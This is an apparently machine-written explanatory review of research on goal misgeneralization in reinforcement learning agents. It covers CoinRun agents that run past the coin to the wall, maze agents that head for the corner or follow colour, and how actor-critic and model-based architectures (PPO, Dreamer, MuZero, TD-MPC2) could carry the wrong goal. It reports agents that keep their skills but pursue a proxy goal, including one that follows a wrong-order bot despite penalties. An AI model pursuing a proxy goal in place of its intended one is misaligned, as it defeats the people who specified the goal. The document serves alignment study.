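# Goal misgeneralization in model-based and actor-critic reinforcement learning agents: the evidence, and how to trace a wrong goal to its source

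## The learned parts of an agent and how each can carry a wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. In goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for. This can happen even when the reward is correct. A modern agent usually contains several neural networks that learn at the same time, and any of them could be the source of the wrong goal. Finding the source requires knowing what each network computes and whether it still runs after training.

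### CoinRun, return and the critic

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A generator builds each level from a seed number, so the supply of levels is practically endless. The agent's character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The coin gives the only reward, and a level ends when the character dies, takes the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel color image and has seven possible actions, according to *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

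Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the game to test which goal an agent had learned. In their training levels, the coin, worth 10, is always next to a wall at the right end of the level. In their test levels, it is at a random place that the character can reach. Such a difference between training and test conditions is called a distribution shift. The intended goal, which the reward is given for, is to reach the coin. Reaching the right-hand wall is a proxy goal, meaning one that coincides with the intended goal in training but not reliably afterwards. During training, an agent that runs for the wall therefore gets the same reward as one that runs for the coin.

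What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. Langosco and colleagues set it to 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away contributes about 9.05 to the return instead of 10.

The policy, or actor, is the learned function that maps the agent's current state to a probability for each action. The critic is the learned function that estimates return. It comes in two forms, one for states and one for a state together with a first action:

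$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s\right], \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a\right]$$

Both expectations assume that the agent keeps following its policy. A good CoinRun critic gives a value near 10 just before the coin and lower values farther away or in front of a dangerous jump. A critic that responds only to the distance from the wall would give the same values as the good critic on every training level, so its training error would be just as small.

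### What counts as a wrong goal

Low reward in the new conditions is not enough to show goal misgeneralization, because an agent can also fail by becoming less competent. Langosco and colleagues separate the two cases by comparing two kinds of explanation for the agent's paths. One kind treats the agent as optimizing a reward function, and the other treats it as a "device", a fixed mapping from observations to actions with no goal. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the test environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the goal-directed explanations.

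In a capability failure, the agent loses the skill to pursue any goal well in new conditions. In CoinRun, it would die or get stuck. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent. The agent earned reward by visiting colored spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered past the obstacles and followed that bot, incurring repeated penalties. It did so even though its observations included its past reward and it would have scored higher by standing still.

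Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, which they provisionally take to mean that it could achieve that goal after a little tuning. Langosco and colleagues have no such requirement, and they say that an agent of this kind might not recognize the coin in a new position. This difference matters when tracing a fault to perception. Langosco and colleagues' definition can count such a case as goal misgeneralization, but under Shah and colleagues' definition the answer depends on how quickly the agent could learn to recognize the coin.

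A badly specified reward is a different problem. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to get the coin but rewarded it for reaching the wall. An agent standing at the wall would then score highly on the reward as written, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both can happen at once, when designers specify the goal imperfectly and what the agent learns also generalizes badly.

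None of these definitions refers to how the agent works internally, and Shah and colleagues state explicitly that it need not represent a goal. Saying that an agent pursues the wall therefore describes its behavior. Blaming its critic is a further claim about mechanism, which needs separate evidence.

### Actor-critic and model-based are not opposites

An agent can be both actor-critic and model-based, because the two labels describe different things. An actor-critic agent learns a policy with the help of a learned estimate of return. A model-based agent uses a model of its environment, learned in the cases here, to predict what would follow from actions it has not taken.

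Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and Dreamer are both actor-critic, but PPO is model-free and Dreamer is model-based. *MuDreamer* (2024) uses both terms for Dreamer, and *IQL-TD-MPC* (2023) describes TD-MPC as a combination of planning with actor-critic learning. Some model-based agents have no actor. PlaNet, which came before Dreamer, searches through many possible action sequences each time it has to act, as Google Research's *Introducing Dreamer* explains. The question of whether the fault lies in the critic or the model therefore applies to Dreamer but not to PPO, which has no model.

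*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) makes a more useful division, between decision-time and background planning. Decision-time planning uses the model to select the next action. Background planning uses the model to improve a policy, which can then act without the model. Dreamer plans in the background, TD-MPC2 plans at decision time, and MuZero does both.

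### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a short loop. Several copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps with the current policy. For every step, the algorithm then computes an advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic had predicted. It starts from the one-step error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

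and adds up the later errors with fading weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

An action with a positive advantage becomes more probable and one with a negative advantage less so. To keep any single update small, PPO maximizes a clipped objective, in which $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2:

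$$L^{CLIP} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The critic learns by reducing the squared error between its estimates and targets computed from the same play. The loop then repeats with fresh play.

In the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues, the policy and the critic are two networks on top of a shared convolutional encoder. The encoder turns the image into an internal state that both take as input.

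In a game with a single reward at the end, the actor learns mostly from the critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so the coin's reward enters the advantage of an action taken 100 steps earlier with a weight of $(0.999 \times 0.95)^{100}$, or about half a percent. Nearly all of the training signal for that action comes from changes in the critic's estimate over the steps that followed.

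At test time, the encoder processes the image, the policy outputs action probabilities, and the agent samples an action from them. Deleting the critic at this point would not change how the agent plays.

### DreamerV3

Dreamer trains mostly on experience simulated by its learned world model. The current standard version is DreamerV3. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of it on more than 150 tasks, including ProcGen, the suite of 16 games that contains the CoinRun version used above.

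DreamerV3 starts training by acting in the actual environment and storing the experience in a buffer. From the stored sequences it learns a world model, which has three parts that matter here. The encoder turns each image into a compact code, the dynamics model predicts the next internal state from the current one and an action, and the reward predictor estimates the immediate reward of a step. DreamerV3 also has a "continue" predictor, which estimates whether the episode goes on, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from the internal state so that the state has to keep what the image shows.

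Next, starting from stored states, the world model and the actor together generate imagined trajectories of 16 steps. No game runs while this happens. The reward predictor supplies the rewards $r_t$, the continue predictor supplies $c_t$, and the critic supplies the values $v_t$ in the return estimate:

$$R^{\lambda}_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left((1-\lambda)\,v_t + \lambda R^{\lambda}_{t+1}\right), \qquad R^{\lambda}_T = v_T$$

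The critic learns to predict these returns, and the actor learns to favor actions whose return exceeds the critic's estimate. The actor therefore never learns directly from the game's true reward, only from the outputs of the reward predictor and the critic. But Hafner and colleagues also train the critic, with a smaller weight, on stored trajectories with their real rewards.

The agent relies heavily on the critic here too, because imagined trajectories are limited to 16 steps. According to Cobbe and colleagues, an optimal CoinRun run takes 50 to 500 steps, so most imagined trajectories would end before reaching a coin, and the critic's value at the last step has to account for all later reward.

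When DreamerV3 acts, it samples from the actor "without lookahead". Most of the world model is unused at this stage, and *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) notes that many of its predictors are rarely used. However, the dynamics model's recurrent network still runs. It updates a memory from past codes and actions, and the actor reads this memory together with the encoder's current code. The same network also predicts forward during imagination in training.

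*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, a newer generation that also learns its behavior inside a world model. Other work, such as *Dream-MPC* (2026), adds a planner to this kind of imagination. What follows about "standard" Dreamer does not apply to such hybrids.

### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, an agent with three learned functions and a planner, which compares imagined action sequences before the agent acts. The representation function, or encoder, turns recent observations into a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward, so it is both the dynamics model and the reward predictor. The prediction function takes a hidden state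 and returns a value and a policy. The value output is the critic. The policy output is a policy prior, which means that it suggests actions but the planner makes the final choice.

The planner is a tree search. It runs a fixed number of simulations before each move, 50 in Atari games and 800 in board games. Each simulation walks down the tree of imagined states and picks, at every state, the action $a$ that maximizes

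$$Q_a + C\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}, \qquad C = c_1 + \ln\left(1 + \frac{n+1}{c_2}\right)$$

$Q_a$ is the average return that earlier simulations found after taking $a$ in that state, $P_a$ is the policy prior's probability for it, and $n_a$ counts how often the search has tried it there. The sum of these counts over all actions is $n$, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set, through $C$, how much the prior counts. An action the search has seldom tried gets a bonus in proportion to the prior, and the bonus shrinks with each visit. When a simulation steps off the known tree at depth $l$, it adds one new state, asks the critic for that state's value $v^l$, and updates the averages along its path with

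$$G^l = v^l, \qquad G^k = r_{k+1} + \gamma\,G^{k+1}$$

worked out backward from the new state to the root, so that each estimate holds the predicted rewards on the way plus the critic's value at the end. After the last simulation, MuZero draws its action in proportion to the visit counts at the root.

Training unrolls the model for five steps along stored play. It fits the predicted reward to the observed reward, the predicted policy to the visit counts of the search, and the predicted value to a few steps of observed reward plus the value that the search returned at the end of those steps.

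In a game like CoinRun, the critic would have the most influence on this search for most of a level. Fifty simulations add at most 50 imagined states, spread over several branches, so while the coin is far away, every predicted reward in the tree should be about zero. The search also rescales $Q_a$ so that the lowest value in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With no rewards in reach, the differences between those values come almost entirely from the critic, so even if it gave only slightly higher values to states near the wall, rescaling would stretch that difference to the full range.

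### TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), an agent that controls simulated robots, has all five learned parts as separate networks: an encoder, a dynamics model, a reward predictor, a critic and a policy prior. It has no decoder. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control. TD-MPC2's planner works with continuous actions such as joint torques, so it would need changes to play CoinRun, where the agent chooses among seven buttons.

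The first four parts train together on stored experience. The encoder and dynamics model learn to predict the next internal state, the reward predictor learns to predict the observed reward, and the critic learns to predict that reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next step. The policy prior trains separately to favor actions that the critic rates highly while keeping some randomness.

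To act, TD-MPC2 draws many candidate sequences of $H$ actions from a bell-shaped distribution and takes a fraction of them from the policy prior. It runs each one through the dynamics model and scores it:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}\,R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^{H}\,Q(z_H, a_H)$$

Here $z_h$ is the imagined internal state after $h$ steps, $R$ is the reward predictor and $Q$ is the critic. The score is the predicted reward over $H$ steps plus the critic's value at the end, where the policy prior supplies the last action (Lin, Wang and colleagues, *TD-M(PC)²*, 2025). The planner shifts its distribution toward the sequences with the best scores and repeats this a fixed number of times. The agent then carries out only the first action and plans again at the next step, as the original TD-MPC already did (*Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, 2022).

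### Which parts run after training

| Part | PPO | DreamerV3 | MuZero | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | runs | runs | runs | runs |
| Dynamics model | none | memory update runs; imagined steps in training only | runs | runs |
| Reward predictor | none | training only | runs | runs |
| Critic | training only | training only | runs | runs |
| Policy | runs and picks the action | runs and picks the action | runs as policy prior | runs as policy prior |
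| Planner (not learned) | none | none | tree search | sampling of action sequences |

PPO and standard Dreamer use the critic to train the policy but not to choose actions after training, while MuZero and TD-MPC2 use it in choosing every action.

A component swap tests a learned part by replacing it with an exact or differently trained version while the other parts stay fixed. Giving a finished PPO agent a perfect critic will not change its behavior, but the original critic may still have led the policy to learn to run for the wall during training. For PPO and Dreamer, the swap therefore has to happen during training. In MuZero or TD-MPC2, swapping the critic after training can change the next action, though a faulty critic may also have affected the policy prior during training.

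Lin and colleagues prove that planners like TD-MPC2's depend less on the critic's accuracy than a policy that takes the action the critic rates highest. Looking $H$ steps ahead multiplies this dependence by at most $\gamma^{H-1}$. The guarantee is weak for short plans. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 5$, the guaranteed reduction is about 4 percent.

### Five suspects

An agent's misbehavior can originate in its critic, dynamics model, policy, reward predictor or encoder, though the last two are easy to overlook.

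People tend to treat the reward predictor as part of "the model", although predicting the reward for a landing is a different task from predicting where a jump will land. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that, for an agent that plans with a learned model, a better transition model (called the dynamics model here) would probably reduce capability failures. But if the learned reward model is biased, the same improvement could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong goal. Someone who blamed "the model" and improved only its predictions of movement could therefore add to the problem.

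Another reason the encoder is easy to overlook is that every other part reads its output. If it discards information about the coin, the critic, the reward predictor and the policy will all seem insensitive to the coin, and a test of any one of them will seem to show that the fault lies there. The risk probably differs between agents. DreamerV3 is trained to reconstruct its input images, which somewhat encourages its encoder to represent the coin. MuZero's hidden state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy, and on levels where the coin is always by the wall, the wall is as useful as the coin for those predictions.

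The planner is not on the list because it learns nothing and has no goal of its own. It can still amplify or mask a fault elsewhere. More than one part can also be wrong at once, and in different ways: in the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues, actor and critic had picked up different proxy goals. Taken one at a time, this is how a wrong goal in each part would look in CoinRun:

- Critic: it gives high values to states beside the right-hand wall and adds nothing for a coin in the middle of the level. In PPO or Dreamer such a critic would have taught the policy to run right, and in MuZero or TD-MPC2 it would also tip the planner's scores toward the wall during play.
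- Reward predictor: it forecasts a reward of 10 for touching the wall and roughly zero for touching a coin anywhere else. A planner could then foresee every jump correctly and still rank the wall above the coin.
- Dynamics model: it predicts that a run to the right ends in contact with a coin, as every successful run in training did. The critic and the reward predictor may then score each imagined state correctly while the agent heads for a coin that exists only in the forecast.
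- Encoder: it gives a coin in the middle of the level the same internal state as an empty stretch of ground. No later part can react to the coin, however well that part has learned its own task.
- Policy: it puts most of its probability on moving right, even in states where the critic's estimates favor turning back for the coin. In PPO or Dreamer that decides the agent's behavior, while in MuZero or TD-MPC2 it only biases which futures the planner examines, and sound scores can override it if the search looks widely enough.

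## Showing that an agent pursues a wrong goal, and which agents have been tested

Experimenters need to show that an agent has a wrong goal before they ask which learned part carries it. Showing this takes five steps. The experimenter chooses an intended goal and a proxy that coincide in training, trains the agent until its skill is robust, and then runs a crossed test, which varies the two goals independently to see which one the agent follows. The experimenter also measures lost skill separately and works out how often an agent that ignores the goal would reach it by accident. Langosco and colleagues took all five steps in CoinRun and most of them in three other games.

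### Choosing two goals that coincide

A proxy goal can survive training only if the agent loses little reward by pursuing it there. Besides the coin and the right-hand wall of CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues built three more pairs of intended and proxy goals from other ProcGen games. In the cheese maze, a mouse has to find cheese that is always in the upper right corner during training, so going to the cheese also means going to the corner. In the line maze, the target is a yellow diagonal line at a random location, so the agent can't rely on location, but the target's color and shape always occur together.

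In Keys and Chests, a less clear-cut case, the agent collects keys in a maze and is rewarded only for opening chests. Each key opens one chest. The training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, so every key is useful, and an agent that collects keys for their own sake and opens chests along the way does well. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn to pursue keys because this gives more frequent feedback than the intended goal of opening chests.

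Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, put the condition into exact form. They call a level $\theta$ non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy reward $\tilde{R}$ is also best for the true reward $R$:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level under reward $R$. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true reward by more than a set amount $C$. Moving the cheese out of the corner usually makes a level distinguishing, but not if the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, because a mouse heading for the corner then picks it up on the way.

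### Training until the skill is robust

Langosco and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. An agent trained on only a few levels can memorize sequences of actions. If the experimenter then moves the coin, the agent will fail, but its failure won't show which goal it was pursuing. The training levels should therefore vary in everything except the link between the intended goal and the wrong one.

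That much training makes it slow to repeat an experiment with many agents. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) shrank the line maze to 5×5 squares and removed its dead ends, which cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes. This made it possible to train more than 1,000 agents, many of them differing only in the random seed that sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

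### The crossed test

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place, the CoinRun agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The mouse from the cheese maze went to the upper right corner no matter where the cheese was. In the line maze, they replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar color and the familiar shape. It chose the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials (95 percent confidence interval about 81 to 94 percent), leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to get to the gem.

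In Keys and Chests, the test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. The agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them and collecting the rest delayed its reward. Occasionally it tried to reach the key symbols in the inventory display in the corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode doing so.

A crossed test can distinguish only between goals that call for different behavior in that test. Langosco and colleagues describe the key-collecting agent's goal as gathering as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. In a comment on an earlier account of the same project, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), adamShimi asked whether "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" would fit as well. The two descriptions differ in what the agent should do once it has every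 key, so its behavior after that point can distinguish them. Similarly, placing the coin randomly in CoinRun separates the goal of reaching the coin from that of reaching the right-hand end of the level, but it does not separate "move right" from "go to the wall". Distinguishing those two took a further experiment with a wall that the character could pass through.

The cleanest design changes one thing at a time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used 122 maze levels with the same walls and the same starting point for the mouse, moved only the cheese, and measured the average return for each cheese position. Differences in return between these levels cannot come from differences in the walls, although the distance to the cheese still varies.

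### Lost skill and accidental success

Shah and colleagues looked for three things in a demonstration of goal misgeneralization. The agent must behave well in training and badly in the new setting, which is the only requirement that a low score meets. It must also clearly keep its skills in the new setting, and there must be some non-trivial task that it still does nearly as well as possible there.

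In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted an episode as a capability failure if the character died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end of the level. However, they counted capability failures on levels like those used in training, and goal misgeneralization on the test levels. An agent could in principle be skillful on the training levels but clumsy on the test levels, so it is safer to record whether the agent got the coin, reached the end of the level without it, or did neither in each test episode.

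Two studies checked for skill in other ways. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents on the proxy reward as well as the true one, and found that the agents with low true scores on the distinguishing levels had high proxy scores there. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how long agents took to reach an object in small mazes. A trained agent took 4 steps on average, while one that moved at random took 96. When offered a blue line and a yellow gem, some agents became much slower, and the choice such an agent finally makes is weak evidence of its goal.

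An agent can look better than it is because a character running to the right will bump into some coins even if the agent ignores them. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by making the coin invisible but still collectable. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so its successes were mostly accidental.

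"The agent ignores the coin" describes the original agents' behavior well, but perhaps not exactly. Even those that had never seen a coin away from the wall missed it and ran to the end less often than the invisible-coin baseline predicts. The coin may still have attracted them slightly. They may also have died more often before reaching either the coin or the end, which would lower the same count.

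In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's small mazes, an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 percent of the time. They therefore treated choosing an object in 80 percent of trials as a full preference for it.

They also found that objects often vanished from the agent's view in the original line maze. The game draws each image at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent, which made lines disappear about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. In many trials, the agent may have taken the gem because it could not see the line. This cannot account for the whole result. Even if the agent took the gem every time the line was invisible, it would have needed to take it in about 78 percent of the remaining trials to reach 89 percent overall. The first agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained with redrawn, clearly visible objects also preferred the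 yellow gem. Still, experimenters should check the image the network actually receives.

### A goal or a fixed rule?

Deciding by eye that an agent is "heading for the corner" leaves room for argument. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, given in the first section, replaces that judgment with a calculation. Each of its two kinds of explanation for a path $\tau$, a reward or a device, gets a probability, averaged over all the candidates of that kind:

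$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each reward $R$ or device $d$ was before anyone saw the path.

Langosco and colleagues made this calculation in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Every accessible square was a possible goal, with equal weight. An agent moves toward its goal but takes a random step with some probability, and the calculation averages over all values of that probability. A device detects only the type of square it is facing, such as a wall, an empty square or the goal, and looks up its next move in a fixed table. It makes random errors in the same way.

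They then constructed four kinds of path. The results are negative log probabilities, so a smaller number means a better explanation:

| Path | Explained by a goal | Explained by a fixed rule | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
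| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the old location, the gap of 15.9 makes a goal about eight million times more probable than a fixed rule, assuming natural logarithms. The test classifies the random path, with its memorized route, as a device. It thus separates wrong goals from lost skill, as intended, but separating wrong goals from right ones still requires the true reward, since both score 0.9999.

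Langosco and colleagues generated the four kinds of path with hand-written rules, not trained networks. They did not apply the calculation to CoinRun, and they say that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible weights for the possible goals are hard to define. The devices in the grid observe almost nothing, so they are poor explanations for any purposeful path. In CoinRun, a device that takes the whole screen as input, always moves right and jumps at obstacles would explain the agent's runs very well. Whether the agent then counted as goal-directed would depend on how much weight that device had at the start. For an agent like Dreamer or MuZero, practical evidence will still have to come from crossed tests.

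### Preferences across hundreds of tests

A single crossed test shows which of two things an agent pursues. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether hundreds of such choices are consistent with one another. They trained 298 PPO agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object of a given color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one training stage and others had two, with a different goal object in the second. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. Some mazes also contained a distractor that gave no reward.

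Brown and Young tested the agents with 24 objects, including a color and two shapes that no agent had been trained to reach. They put two objects at a time in a maze, which gives 276 pairs, and ran each agent 100 times with each pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

Nothing in training requires these choices to be consistent with one another. To check whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent, as chess ratings do for players, and predicted the choice between objects $A$ and $B$ with

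$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. The predictions were correct for 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent's choices among unfamiliar objects therefore mostly follow a single ranking, which is better evidence of a stable goal than one choice repeated many times.

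The ranking also depends on the agent's earlier training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds, though the second stage never rewarded either. But when the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, agents came to prefer red even more strongly and developed little preference for crosses.

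Brown and Young account for both effects with a small model of training. It represents an object by a list of features $\phi$ and gives the object the value $\phi \cdot S w$. The vector $w$ holds ten numbers that change in training, and the matrix $S$ describes how readily each feature gains value and how features affect one another. Training on a goal with features $\phi_g$ moves $w$ from its starting point $w_0$ to approximately

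$$w = w_0 + \frac{\tau^{-1}-\phi_g\cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g\rVert^{2}}\;S^{T}\phi_g$$

where $\tau$ sets how much value the goal object has when training stops. The change runs only in the direction $S^T\phi_g$, so a second stage mostly leaves alone the features that its goal lacks, and earlier preferences survive. If the new goal shares a feature with the old one, its value $\phi_g\cdot S w_0$ is already high at the start. The gap in the numerator is then small, and the new feature gains little.

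The full model had an average prediction error of 0.151. A version that used only the last training stage was clearly worse, at 0.204, while one that used all the stages but ignored their order was almost as accurate, at 0.153. So an agent's goal can depend on rewards it stopped receiving long ago, although the order of the stages usually matters less than their content. Anyone tracing a wrong goal to a learned part should record everything the agent trained on. However, Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, and all their agents used PPO and the same network design.

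### Why color won in one maze and shape in another

In Brown and Young's tests, shape influenced the agents' choices more than color on average, whereas color had more influence in the line maze of Langosco and colleagues. Brown and Young relate their result to earlier findings that convolutional networks tend to classify by shape. But the agents in the line maze also used convolutional networks, so this tendency cannot explain the difference.

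Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments suggest that the agent goes to the yellow gem instead of the red line because of how the network receives images. A color image arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent trained on a yellow line can therefore find it using only the red grid or only the green one. If it uses the green one, a red line is hard to detect, and invisible against a black background, but the yellow gem still shows up.

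Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave 100 agents, trained identically except for their random seeds, a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Most of them strongly preferred the gem, but many preferred the line when it was green. With a black background, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green one. An agent's preference for green lines over red ones predicted whether it would choose the yellow gem over the red line, with an $R^2$ of 0.56.

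This may remove most of the conflict. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green grid, so an agent that relies on that grid can see both. The agents that chose the line were therefore choosing by shape, as Brown and Young's agents tended to. In Brown and Young's mazes, familiar shapes were probably visible in most colors. The walls were black and agents could find black objects, so the floor must have been some other color. If the floor was light, a red cross and a blue cross would both look dark in the green grid, and an agent that had learned to recognize one could recognize the other.

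The preference for shape over color also depends on the particular objects. In Brown and Young's fitted model, a cross had a strength of 8.9, and a ring and a plus sign each had 6.1. Among the colors, blue had 4.8, red had 4.5, and black, the color of the walls, was weakest at 1.6. A diamond had only 3.5, less than blue or red, and the agent they trained on a red diamond accordingly preferred red objects strongly and diamonds only weakly. The finding that shape beats color is an average over these shapes and colors and could change with a different set.

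Some of the evidence does not fit this explanation neatly. In the earlier version of the line maze that jbkjr and Langosco describe, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem. It chose by color even though neither object was a line that might have vanished from the picture. An $R^2$ of 0.56 also leaves much of the variation between agents unexplained. Training Brown and Young's agents on yellow objects, or testing the objects of both studies in one maze, would check the explanation directly. If it is right, the apparent preference about goals began with what the network could detect, and the encoder would be the first part to examine.

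The random seed can affect which goal an agent learns. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A fault traced in one trained agent may therefore be absent from the next, even if the training procedure is unchanged.

### How far the training levels decide the outcome

Changing the training levels can also change the outcome. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, goal misgeneralization in CoinRun fell sharply. The commenter adamShimi read their plot as a drop to about a third, and noticed that capability failures went up. Perhaps those agents had learned that running right was not enough but had not yet become good at anything more complicated. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the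 rightmost fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level at test time.

The wrong goal was harder to remove in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region step by step. The agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though by then the cheese was often not in the corner itself.

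Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this dependence systematically. Suppose that a share $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing and that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it can stop at the policy that pursues the proxy when $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can do badly on distinguishing test levels.

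Their experiments used three small grid games: one with a mouse and cheese that is usually in the corner, one with a mouse and cheese that is usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. With ordinary PPO training on randomly drawn levels, agents misgeneralized in the corner game and in Keys and Chests until about 10 percent of the training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1 percent was enough. The share needed varies by game, and the 2 percent that helped so much in CoinRun would not have been enough in two of these games.

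They compared this with training that seeks out the agent's worst levels. The regret of a policy in a level is the difference between the best possible return and the return it gets:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret on levels where the cheese is there and high regret on levels where it is elsewhere. A procedure that keeps choosing high-regret levels will therefore show the mouse more and more levels with the cheese elsewhere, even if they were rare initially. In theory, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any test distribution over the same set of levels.

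In the corner game, every regret-based method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried led to the right goal when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing ones, but ordinary training did not. The strongest method, which edited levels and calculated the best possible return exactly, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. Few real tasks allow this exact calculation. In Keys and Chests, the same editing method did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best return from the agent's own past successes. The estimates were misleading because the agent was unlikely to get high returns by chance where chests were rare.

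The agents in these comparisons had the same network design and used PPO for every update. They differed only in their training levels, and changing the levels could turn a wrong goal into a right one. So if someone trains a PPO agent and a Dreamer agent on different levels and only one misgeneralizes, the result doesn't show whether the world model made a difference.

### Which algorithms the demonstrations used

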